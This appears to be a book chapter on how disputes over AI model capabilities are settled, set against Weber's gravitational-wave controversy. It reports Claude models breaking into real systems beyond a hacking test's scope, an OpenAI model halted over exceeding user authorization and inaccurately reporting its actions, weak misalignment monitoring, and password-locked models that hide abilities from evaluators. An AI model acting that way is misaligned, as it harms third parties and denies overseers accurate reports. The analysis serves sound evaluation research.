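David Douglass found the programming error in Weber's analysis because he had a copy of Weber's tape. When Collins asked physicists in the 1970s whose work they believed, he learned that they also relied on trust, but a doubter could ask for the data or build another detector. Someone who doubts a claim about an unreleased AI model can usually do neither. The developer often owns the model, runs the test, sells the product and decides what to publish. It may have good reasons to withhold details, since a full account of a hacking test could help attackers. So when a dispute about AI capabilities closes, it is often because people accept somebody's word for evidence they haven't seen.

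### Who belongs to the core set

The core set in AI evaluation includes the developers' own testing teams, who know what their companies left out of their reports, and outside testers who work with the developers' permission, such as METR and SecureBio. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. The core set also includes government institutes such as AISI and a few academics, including those who built ExploitBench. Customers, investors, legislators, journalists and most university researchers have to rely on these people.

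Weber could not choose his critics, but a developer decides which outsiders may examine an unreleased model. This keeps some of the most determined skeptics out of the core set. Those admitted can still disagree with the developer or speak publicly. In August 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the intended scope of a hacking test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. Anthropic published its own analysis in October alongside a further report from AISI, which is about as close as AI evaluation has come to several laboratories analyzing the same tape.

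Preparing evidence for an outsider can also expose mistakes. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking evaluations. It had found them by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while gathering material for METR, the company noticed that its search had missed a set of transcripts. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

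### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a similar problem in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of nuclear missile guidance. Much of the evidence was secret, and nobody could test the missiles under wartime conditions. American crews fired test missiles from California across the Pacific, but in a war with the Soviet Union the missiles would have flown over the Arctic. People disagreed about whether missiles that were accurate on the test route would also be accurate on the wartime one.

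MacKenzie found that people's doubts about missile accuracy depended on their relation to the program. The engineers who produced the figures knew how much judgment went into them and were fairly uncertain. Officials and planners who were committed to the missiles but only used the figures were much more confident. People hostile to the program, such as advocates of bombers, were the most doubtful. If uncertainty is plotted against distance from the work, the curve starts high, dips for the committed users and rises again for the opponents. MacKenzie called the dip the certainty trough. The curve is a sketch and isn't based on measurements.

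MacKenzie's account refines Collins's remark that distance lends enchantment, because it holds that distance makes people more confident only if they are also committed. But the people closest to the work aren't always the doubtful ones. In *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), a study of climate modelers, the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen found that the builders of models could be less alert to their weaknesses than scientists who worked nearby. Modelers also used and promoted their models, as AI developers do, so producers and users were often the same people.

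Some AI disputes partly fit the trough, in that the specialists admit doubt. AISI was careful to say what its tests of Mythos Preview could not show. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) described much of the withheld evidence as having "multiple plausible interpretations" and said researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain about it.

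The rest of the curve is harder to find. LeCun was hostile to Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview, but he sounded sure they were wrong rather than uncertain about them. It is also unclear who the committed users are. They could be customers who are committed to the product and confident that it is safe, or campaigners who are committed to the view that AI is dangerous and confident in every alarming test. The evidence is also limited to a few public remarks from people who chose to speak. A proper test would ask evaluators, customers and critics how probable they thought the same claim was, but nobody seems to have published one.

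### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much can depend on a reader with more access. In one part, the company argued that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that act on goals their developers did not intend. On October 20, METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

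Anthropic built its argument from eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has missed. Others concern safeguards. If such misalignment existed, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that the company could prevent a catastrophe.

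METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put much less weight on the safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

The difference in reasons matters because the models keep improving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe requires a model to be capable of causing one, to be misaligned and to get past the safeguards. Someone who relies on alignment and safeguards might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 2% and 20%, each assuming the ones before it. Someone who relies on the model being too weak might give 2%, 25% and 40%. Both estimate the risk at 0.2%. If the next model is certainly capable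 enough and nothing else changes, the first person's estimate rises to 0.4% and the second's to 10%. Readers told only that METR and Anthropic agree about the risk would not learn of this difference.

METR had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, and they led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who assumed that the withheld material resembled the published material would therefore have been too optimistic. METR could tell the public that the withheld material was less favorable to Anthropic, but outsiders still had to trust its judgment of how much less.

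METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, went further. It came from a separate assessment in which METR had much better access. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Readers can't judge this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about risk, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Slowing competitors is good for business and may also be good for safety if they are reckless, so outsiders can't tell from this explanation which motive decided a particular redaction. METR did at least have the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted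 material.

Months of public use can make up for some missing evidence. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion about automated research if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months by then. METR had run its own evaluations, and no one had reported that the model had automated a key field of research. This kind of check is not available for a model that the company has not released.

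### How independent the reviewers are

All three reviews accepted that the risk was low, which was also the conclusion that suited Anthropic. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties could not audit the company. Gyges also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has.

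The objection is a good reason to discount METR's agreement with Anthropic, since friendly reviewers might give a company the benefit of the doubt, but a weaker reason to discount METR's criticisms. An outsider can therefore put considerable weight on the finding that Anthropic's monitoring looked worse in the full report, and less on the verdict that the risk was low. Gyges's point about authority holds even if METR's staff are scrupulous, because a reviewer who can lose access has some reason to be tactful.

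Anthropic has since changed the terms. Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun that from October 15 the company gave six people from METR company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis, but the November redactions show that they still aren't free to publish all the evidence for their conclusions.

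### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

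The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak recalled being told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. The researchers may have shared something OpenAI was entitled to protect, or OpenAI may have used a confidentiality rule to punish candor. The researchers may also have broken a rule that was too strict for the work they were supposed to do. The effect on evaluators may be similar in each case. If employees believe that speaking frankly with METR could get them fired, they will say less, and METR may not be able to tell whether a quiet employee has nothing to report. A written rule,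 agreed in advance, on what staff may tell evaluators would reduce this problem and make similar disputes easier to judge.

### Cryptographic weaknesses without details

In the first week of December 2026, governments and companies asked the public to accept a claim while providing almost no evidence for it. On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. It urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. In a separate statement that day, the NSA and two other US agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

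On Saturday, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed the discoveries in a joint statement, writing that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the US post-quantum standards. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when.

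The closest thing to outside confirmation had come from Britain two days earlier. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports a briefing by Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre. He told journalists that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", and that it concerned algorithms now in use. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

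This corroboration is less independent than it sounds. Whitehouse said that his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and the Americans had learned of it from the companies. His word is strong evidence if British mathematicians checked the result, but he may have been passing on an American assessment, and Martin's report does not show which. If both companies found the same weakness, that would be close to a replication, but the joint statement does not show whether they did.

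Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had announced a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards themselves, and many people confused the two. Whitehouse said the newer discovery was "not in the same ballpark". *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. They were right about the public evidence, but the government was describing something it had not made public. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how severe the threat was. Cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity stocks soared, although investors had no better information.

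In July, by contrast, Anthropic described in detail two attacks its researchers had found using Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use, so the company could publish them safely. If an attack recovers a secret key, other cryptographers can run the code and see whether the key works, without having to trust the discoverer. In December secrecy ruled out such a check, though publishing would presumably have risked much greater harm.

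Outsiders could check a few things related to the claim. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. Anyone who connects to a company's website can see which kinds of encryption its server offers, so outsiders can check part of that promise. But a company might make the same move as a precaution, so the move is weak evidence of how bad the weaknesses are. Bloomingbit relayed a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. If the report is correct, it narrows the possibilities, but readers again have to rely on someone who has seen more. The joint statement also contains no hash commitment, a short code that would later let the companies prove what they knew at the time.

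People could act without settling any of this. The British agency already wanted organizations to move their most important systems by the end of 2030, and it kept that date after the discovery. Starting sooner costs relatively little for an organization that has to move anyway, so moderate trust in the companies is enough to justify it. An investor deciding whether to sell Bitcoin needed to know which algorithm was weak and how practical the attack was, and moderate trust was not much help with that.

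### What experts can say without access

In September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model because of safety concerns. It said these included whether the model stayed within what users had authorized and whether it accurately reported what it had done. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected comments from British academics, who had to rely on OpenAI's announcement.

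They could explain the general problem well. Fazl Barez of Oxford pointed out that permission to pursue a goal is not permission to do anything that might achieve it, and that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying fault. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's described research showing that groups of AI agents can behave in ways that tests of single agents don't predict.

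They could say much less about the model itself. Barez noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined its terms, and he offered his own interpretation of them. Baronchelli said that nobody could tell from OpenAI's disclosures how dangerous the model would have been. That remark is more useful than a confident guess because it identifies what the announcement left out. Barez also wanted independent oversight, so that such decisions would not depend only on a company's voluntary process.

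Neither of them questioned whether the problem was real. People readily believe a company that reports a fault in its own product when doing so delays the launch. OpenAI might have faced more doubt if it had announced that the model was safe.

### The marketing objection

Some critics won't accept even a company's report that its own model is dangerous, because they think it advertises the product. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes the two companies as preparing for potentially record-breaking public share offerings. They have to persuade investors that the business is growing fast and governments that the models are not unacceptably dangerous. One announcement can help with both. When OpenAI declared Astra Critical and restricted its strongest hacking functions, investors could conclude that the model was powerful, and governments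 that the company was careful.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly answered a related charge in October from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin had listed actions that seemed to contradict the company's warnings, such as spending heavily on computing power to speed up its own AI research. Amodei replied with steps that had been good for safety but bad for business, including very strict biology filters, the delay of Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He conceded that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the steps were expensive, but thinks other legitimate considerations had forced the company to take several of them.

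Companies also have reasons to play down danger. One of Calvin's examples was a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents in which Claude broke into real systems were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The company later walked this back, and Amodei agreed that it could have handled the matter better.

The incentive probably depends on the kind of danger. Banks and governments will pay for a model that is frighteningly good at hacking, but nobody wants to buy one that attacks strangers during a test. A company that wanted to please customers would therefore exaggerate what its models can do and understate how often they get out of control. The letter to Congress and the monitoring examples missing from the public risk report both fit the prediction about understatement, though two cases don't establish a pattern.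 The marketing objection is therefore more plausible against claims about ability than against admissions of misbehavior.

Even a plausible motive for making a claim can't show that the claim is false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and the company would announce the ability 90% of the time if it were real. If the company would also announce it 60% of the time when it wasn't real, the announcement should raise the reader's estimate only to about 39%. If a false announcement would hurt the company enough that it would make one only 10% of the time, the estimate should rise to about 79%. A strong motive can make the announcement nearly worthless as evidence, but the estimate would fall below 30% only if the company were more likely to announce the ability when it wasn't real than when it was.

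A suspicious reader should check the evidence, as Stenberg did when his team went through the Mythos Preview report on curl. The check partly confirmed both his suspicion and the model's ability. He could do this because he had the report and the code, but no outside cryptographer could check the weaknesses announced in December.

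## What measurement can settle in AI that it could not settle for Weber

Secrecy kept outsiders from testing the December claims about cryptography. Evaluators with access to a model have advantages that Weber and his critics lacked. A language model is a file, so two laboratories can examine the same model, and they can often repeat a test within days. Anyone can check some kinds of success without trusting the person who reports them.

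| | Weber's bars | AI models | What this can close | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people copy the object exactly? | No, each group built its own bar | Yes, if they have the weights | Whether two laboratories got different results because they tested different models | Which prompts, tools and budget were adequate |
| Can they repeat the test cheaply? | No, a run took weeks and the same waves never came back | Usually, except in trials with people | Whether a result was luck | Errors that every run shares |
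| Is there an independent check of success? | No | Yes, for exploits and formal proofs | Whether the model's output works | How much people helped, and what a failure means |
| Can they plant a known signal? | Yes, an artificial pulse | Yes, a deliberately hidden ability | Whether a method finds abilities hidden that way | Whether natural abilities are similar |
| Does a better instrument arrive soon? | No, the first accepted detection came in 2015 | Often within months | Comparisons between existing models | What to decide in the meantime |

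### Testing the same model twice

Weber could blame the IBM group's null result on its small bar, but two laboratories that start from identical model weights can't blame the model for a difference between their results. If one reports a 60% success rate on a hacking task and the other 20%, the cause must be the prompts, tools, computing budget, scoring or luck.

If one laboratory reports a 60% success rate for a model and a second reports a lower one, shared code lets them find out which difference in their methods is responsible. The second laboratory can run the first's code unchanged. If it also gets 60%, it can substitute its own prompt, then its own tools, then its own budget, and see when the rate falls. Weber and his critics could make this kind of comparison with tapes of data, but they could not swap parts between two bar detectors and then record the same waves again.

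Code also weakens the second step of the experimenter's regress, where Collins's argument relies on skills that nobody can fully write down. Much of an evaluator's skill at elicitation goes into the scaffolding, which is text, so beginners can copy it and get the expert's result without understanding why it works. Experts still need judgment to decide when more prompting would be futile, so copying does more to confirm a success than a null result.

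Transcripts record what a model wrote and what its tools returned, so they help explain failures. They can show that the model reasoned badly or refused, or that a tool crashed. Two groups that score the same attempt differently can point to the line in the transcript they disagree about.

Laboratories also need a way to confirm that their copies match. Andrew Sutherland of MIT had to do this in November when he checked a very large computer-readable proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that 8,322 files from a standard library matched the official copies byte for byte. For another file he compared hashes, which are short codes that a program computes from a file and that change if even one character of the file changes. A developer could publish the hash of the weights it tested, and a government institute with a copy could confirm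 that it had the same snapshot.

Outside testers often have no copy of the model, however. They send prompts to the developer's servers and rely on the developer to tell them which snapshot they are testing. If the developer retires a snapshot and lets nobody else run it, the old results become like Weber's events of 1969, in that people can reanalyze the records but can't repeat the observations.

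### Repeating the test

AISI ran only ten attempts per model, so the gap between Mythos Preview's April snapshot and GPT-5.5 could well have been luck. If the same success rates of 60% and 30% held over 100 attempts each, the difference would be 30 percentage points, give or take 13, and luck would no longer be a serious explanation. More attempts would not remove a fault that every run shared. Weber could collect more data, but he could not observe the earlier waves again.

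How easily a measurement can be repeated depends on the task. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview built an elaborate exploit that gave an ordinary Linux user full control of the machine, in less than a day and for less than $2,000. Several laboratories could afford to repeat that many times. The biology trial needed a summer of laboratory sessions, and a repeat would need new volunteers, so uplift is still slow to measure.

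### Successes that anyone can check

The laser builders Collins studied knew their lasers worked when the beam vaporized concrete. Some hacking tasks have a nearly as good sign of success. Carlini and colleagues used Address Sanitizer, a tool that detects when a program misuses its memory. If an input triggers the tool, the flaw is real, no matter who found it. The team had earlier reported 112 Firefox bugs found with Opus 4.6, and all proved genuine.

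Such a check applies only to the system it ran on. Mythos Preview's 181 Firefox exploits worked against a test program that imitated part of the browser without its sandbox, the barrier that stops a hijacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer. They prove that the model could take over that part of Firefox, but an attacker would still have to get past the sandbox to control someone's machine. The 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw was also real, but Anthropic's researchers thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit, so a person can accept that the flaw exists and still doubt that it is dangerous.

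Formal mathematics has a stronger check. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step, and it ran to 17 million lines. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics. The communities had confirmed that

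- the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib is the right one, which experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted;
- Alpöge's code compiles, as dozens of people reported, all obtaining the same exported proof file;
- the code proves exactly that statement, according to two independent programs that compared them;
- the proof is valid, according to several checkers by different people in different programming languages.

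Comparing the statements matters because Lean code can be correct and still prove something other than the paper's theorem. Eight days before Alpöge's release, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, warned that AI-written Lean code needs such tests. OpenAI had published 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with some Lean code. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quoted the post's finding that in about 38 of 290 cases, or about 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. For one paper, on a problem open since 1960, the code proved only a corollary.

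### Who checks the checker

Readers of a Lean proof have to trust the kernel, the program that checks the proof, but not the proof's author. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's creator acknowledged that AI agents had become very good at finding flaws in software, including the kernel. Some flaws would let the kernel accept a false proof. A second program can check the kernel's result, but it may have flaws too, and the regress seems to start again.

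Lean's developers responded partly by adding more checkers. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, counts 36 in a public comparison. He also supervised Claude as it wrote a new checker, con-leche, and a formal proof that con-leche cannot accept a false result, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof.

Nanoda, a checker written in Rust that does not share the official kernel's code, also accepted the Riemann proof. This helps answer two objections a doubter could raise about con-leche. One is that relying on it is circular, because confidence in con-leche depends on the same kernel whose mistakes it is meant to guard against. The other is that Claude both wrote con-leche and helped find the proof. For a false proof to get through, programs by different people would all have to fail on it. That is possible, as Weber's unusual waves were, but nobody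 has offered a reason to believe it.

Doubters can also repeat the work. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks and published the scripts, as he explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In Sutherland's run, nanoda checked the full proof in less than 28 minutes. Weber's critics could not have given him a detector to try that quickly.

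### What the Riemann proof left open

The certification established that the hypothesis is true but did not make the proof intelligible. Rubinstein's guide to it had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Some people outside mathematics did not accept even that the hypothesis was true. In *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026), the journalist Jesse Singal criticizes the many people who amplified a supposed debunking. This is the reverse of rhetorical closure, because the specialists had stopped arguing about the theorem while part of the public had not.

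Informed people also disagreed about what the proof implied for AI. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stressed that Alpöge had guided the work extensively, and thought current AI could not have done it alone. He pointed out that the project relied on Lean and Mathlib, which have no equivalent in medicine or business, and compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory, which did not generalize to much else.

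Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the opposite reading from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the obvious "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI, one named in advance over three decades. He expects the methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI.

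Marcus and Yudkowsky could both cite Alpöge's announcement. Alpöge wrote that he had guided the work to the right situation, by analogy with a simpler problem, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus emphasizes the guidance, while Yudkowsky emphasizes what Claude did after it.

Marcus is right that the episode doesn't show what Claude can do without a brilliant mathematician. He called the result inelegant partly because of its supposed length of 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later admitted this figure was a joke, and gives the real length as 60,000 pages. Yudkowsky's inference also has a gap, because a computer can check a proof quickly and with near certainty, whereas an experiment in AI research may need weeks of computing and give a noisy answer. Whether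 the methods carry over to such experiments is still unknown.

An experiment could narrow the disagreement over guidance. Researchers could give the same snapshot of Claude only Alpöge's starting idea, see how far it gets, and then add more of his hints. They could also pair it with other mathematicians. The snapshot would have to predate the announcement, because a later model might have been trained on the proof. The experiment is therefore possible only if Anthropic keeps the old weights and lets researchers use them.

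### Proving possession without publishing

Someone who finds a software flaw can't always release an exploit for it, because attackers could use the exploit before the software's maintainers fix the flaw. In April, Anthropic dealt with this by publishing hashes. Its full list has 15 entries for reports and exploits, with targets including web browsers, operating systems, a phone's lock screen and cryptography libraries.

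Anthropic ran each document through SHA-3, a public hashing method, and posted the resulting hash. Nobody can work backward from the hash to the document. Once the flaw is fixed, the company publishes the document, and anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the posted one. It is practically impossible to construct two documents with the same hash, so a match shows that Anthropic already had the document when it posted the hash. Carlini and colleagues promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. For a flaw reported on the day of their post, the deadline would have been August 20.

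Until then, the hash shows very little. The researchers note that the files "could be empty". Outsiders can judge the exploit only once they can run it, though they will then know that the company did not write it after publishing the hash. A dishonest company could publish hashes of many documents, including worthless ones, and reveal only the good ones, but readers of a public list of hashes would see how many documents it never revealed.

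A commitment can also reveal the secret if the hashed text is easy to guess. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI had published a hash of only the weakened algorithm's name in December. Anyone could have hashed the name of every algorithm in use until one matched. The standard way to prevent this is to add a long random string to the document before hashing it and reveal the string later. This would have let the companies commit to a precise claim without helping attackers.

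### Secret signals in the detectors

A hash shows that somebody had a result, but evaluators who find nothing need evidence that they would have noticed an ability if it were there. Weber's critics used artificial pulses to get this kind of evidence. Later gravitational-wave scientists made the test harder with blind injections, in which a fake signal secretly goes into the detectors and the scientists have to analyze it without knowing whether it is real. This tests their judgment as well as the equipment, since people who know that a pulse is coming will look harder for it.

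Collins followed the analysis of two of these injections, which became known as the Equinox Event and Big Dog. He found that the scientists still had to agree on what the data meant, even though the organizers knew where each signal came from. Their analysis depended on assumptions and customary procedures that no calculation or logic could prove correct.

Such a choice can arise when analysts count chance matches. To estimate how often matches occur by chance, later analysts, like Weber's group, shifted one detector's record in time against another's. If one record contains a loud pulse, some shifts will line it up with ordinary noise in the other, producing a chance match. If the analysts keep those matches, loud chance events seem more common, which weakens the case that the pulse is a real signal. If they remove them, they have already assumed that the pulse is not noise, which is what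 they were trying to find out.

After a blind injection, the organizers revealed the answer, so the scientists could compare it with their verdict and learn whether their procedures were too cautious or too bold. They cannot do this with a real candidate, because nobody knows the answer.

### Models with a locked ability

AI researchers can plant a known ability in a model and then see whether testers find it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test on models that are small by today's standards. The researchers trained each model to perform well when its prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model, so an evaluator without the password would see only the weaker performance.

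The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning the model without using the password. They tested four main skills: writing code, solving mathematics problems, finding mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions. They used the model's performance with the password as the upper limit to aim for.

| What the testers had | How much hidden ability they recovered |
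|---|---|
| Good worked examples, for tasks with long answers | Often most of it from a single example; 512 examples were little better than four |
| Good worked examples, for multiple-choice questions | Most of it, but only after a few hundred examples |
| Good examples of finding mistakes in code | A large gap to the ceiling remained |
| Mediocre examples from another model | More than that model's own level, but often far below the ceiling |
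| No examples, only a way to mark answers right or wrong | Most of it for code and for finding mistakes, much less for mathematics |

Without examples, the method relies on the model sometimes producing a good answer that training can reward. The result in mathematics was weak because the locked model was imitating a model so bad at mathematics that it rarely produced a good answer.

More surprisingly, unlocking one skill often unlocked others, even when they had different passwords. That is encouraging for evaluators who have good examples in only one area. But Greenblatt and colleagues thought the results with mediocre examples weakened the conclusions one could draw from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which had used examples from an earlier Claude. Good examples also become harder to get as models improve, since nobody can write them for a skill that exceeds human ability. Evaluators can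 then only reward correct answers, which requires the model to produce some on its own.

### Whether a planted ability resembles a natural one

One of the physicists in the Weber dispute worried that an electrostatic push on one end of a bar was a poor stand-in for a gravitational wave. The same objection applies to locked models, as Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge. A locked model may follow a simple rule, such as doing well only when the password is present, whereas a natural ability may stay hidden for more complicated reasons. They add that they had specially trained the hidden skill, which may make it easier to bring out, and that a real model might never show enough of an ability for training to reward it.

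They tested part of the objection with a toy task. Some small models learned the skill first and then a lock that hid it, while others had the lock from the start of training. Testers eventually unlocked the second group too, but needed two to four times as much data. The way an ability is hidden therefore affects how hard it is to find, though in this case the effect was not huge.

The two readers of a null result described earlier show how far such an experiment can persuade a skeptic. Both began with a 30% chance that a model had a dangerous ability. Suppose the testers' method unlocks 95% of planted abilities. The trusting reader thinks there is a 90% chance that a natural ability would behave like a planted one, while the doubtful reader thinks the chance is 30%. For simplicity, assume the method never finds an ability that behaves differently from the planted ones. After a null result,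 the trusting reader's estimate falls to about 6% and the doubtful reader's to about 23%. Without the planted abilities, a null result had left their estimates at 8% and 24%. The experiment barely changes the doubtful reader's estimate, because this reader now doubts that natural abilities behave like planted ones, instead of doubting the testers' skill.

The philosopher Slobodan Perovic has examined a similar problem at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. Franklin had defended calibration as a check independent of the result, but Perovic argues that the two are closely connected at the collider. Physicists use collisions that produce top quarks to correct their measurements of jets, which are sprays of particles, and they need measurements of jets to study the top quark. When they calculate the top quark's mass, they also set the mass of another particle, the W boson, to the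 average from all the relevant experiments.

Perovic denies that this apparent circle leads back to the experimenter's regress, which he thinks relies on too crude a picture of how calibration and measurement are related. He compares the different kinds of calibration to ways of checking a mercury thermometer. One can check it against a gas thermometer, which works on a different physical principle, or against other mercury thermometers whose containers expand differently. The second check is less independent, but it can still expose a fault in a container.

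A password-locked model can share the weaknesses of the evaluation it is meant to check, because it is the same kind of network as the model under test, and in the main experiments fine-tuning both hid the ability and recovered it. Evaluators can make the check more informative by adding cases with different weaknesses, such as models locked from the start of training and old models whose natural abilities were discovered late. For instance, a team that had never seen the improved scaffolding for GPT-4 Turbo could apply its usual procedure to the same snapshot and the same buffer overflows. If its score stayed near the original 5%, readers would have good reason to distrust its null results on newer models.

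If a method passed all of these checks, a skeptic would have to describe a kind of hiding that defeats it on the new model but not on the others. AI researchers still have less to check a method against than physicists did. Several experiments had measured the W boson before anyone used it at the collider, but nobody has a comparable catalog of naturally hidden abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues also did not try to imitate a developer that deliberately protects a hidden ability against fine-tuning.

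### A different kind of instrument

Evaluators might rely less on getting a model to display its abilities if they could look for them inside the model through interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models can behave identically even though one reasons soundly and the other uses a brittle shortcut. Examining the mechanism might reveal this difference, which a score can't show.

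Some researchers think a claim about a model's insides must be open to refutation, hold up when others repeat the work, and predict behavior that nobody has yet seen. They think many current claims do not meet these standards. In one case, researchers gave a model text formatted as chat and identified an internal feature connected with refusing requests. The feature did not carry over when the model read ordinary web text. An evaluator who relied on a feature like that could conclude that a model lacked some tendency only because the test used the wrong kind of text.

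A new instrument has its own calibration problem. Password-locked models could help, since researchers know the ability is there and can test whether their method detects it without the password.

Harder benchmarks have arrived much faster than reliable interpretability, but models soon saturate them. An evaluator may need a new test for the next model, whereas a physicist could use a better detector for years.

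### Agreeing on the test beforehand

Better tools don't stop people from choosing a standard after they see who benefits from it. Levine's random numbers showed how misleading such choices can be. A common remedy is pre-registration, in which researchers publish the procedure, the analysis and which results would count for or against the claim before they run the test. A developer that wants to keep a dangerous test confidential could publish a hash of the plan beforehand and reveal the plan later.

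Pre-registration prevents selection, but it doesn't ensure that the criterion is a good one. Claude Opus 4.5 scored slightly above the limit Anthropic had set in advance for ruling out its old research threshold, and the company argued that the tasks were too narrow to determine whether the model had reached that threshold. The argument was reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had said beforehand what it would conclude from a score above the limit.

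By Yudkowsky's account, people had named an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. The prediction, as he describes it, was too vague to work as a pre-registration, because it did not specify how much a human could help or commit skeptics to any conclusion if the event occurred. When AI did help to prove the hypothesis, Marcus could therefore call the result amazing and still deny that it had much bearing on other fields.

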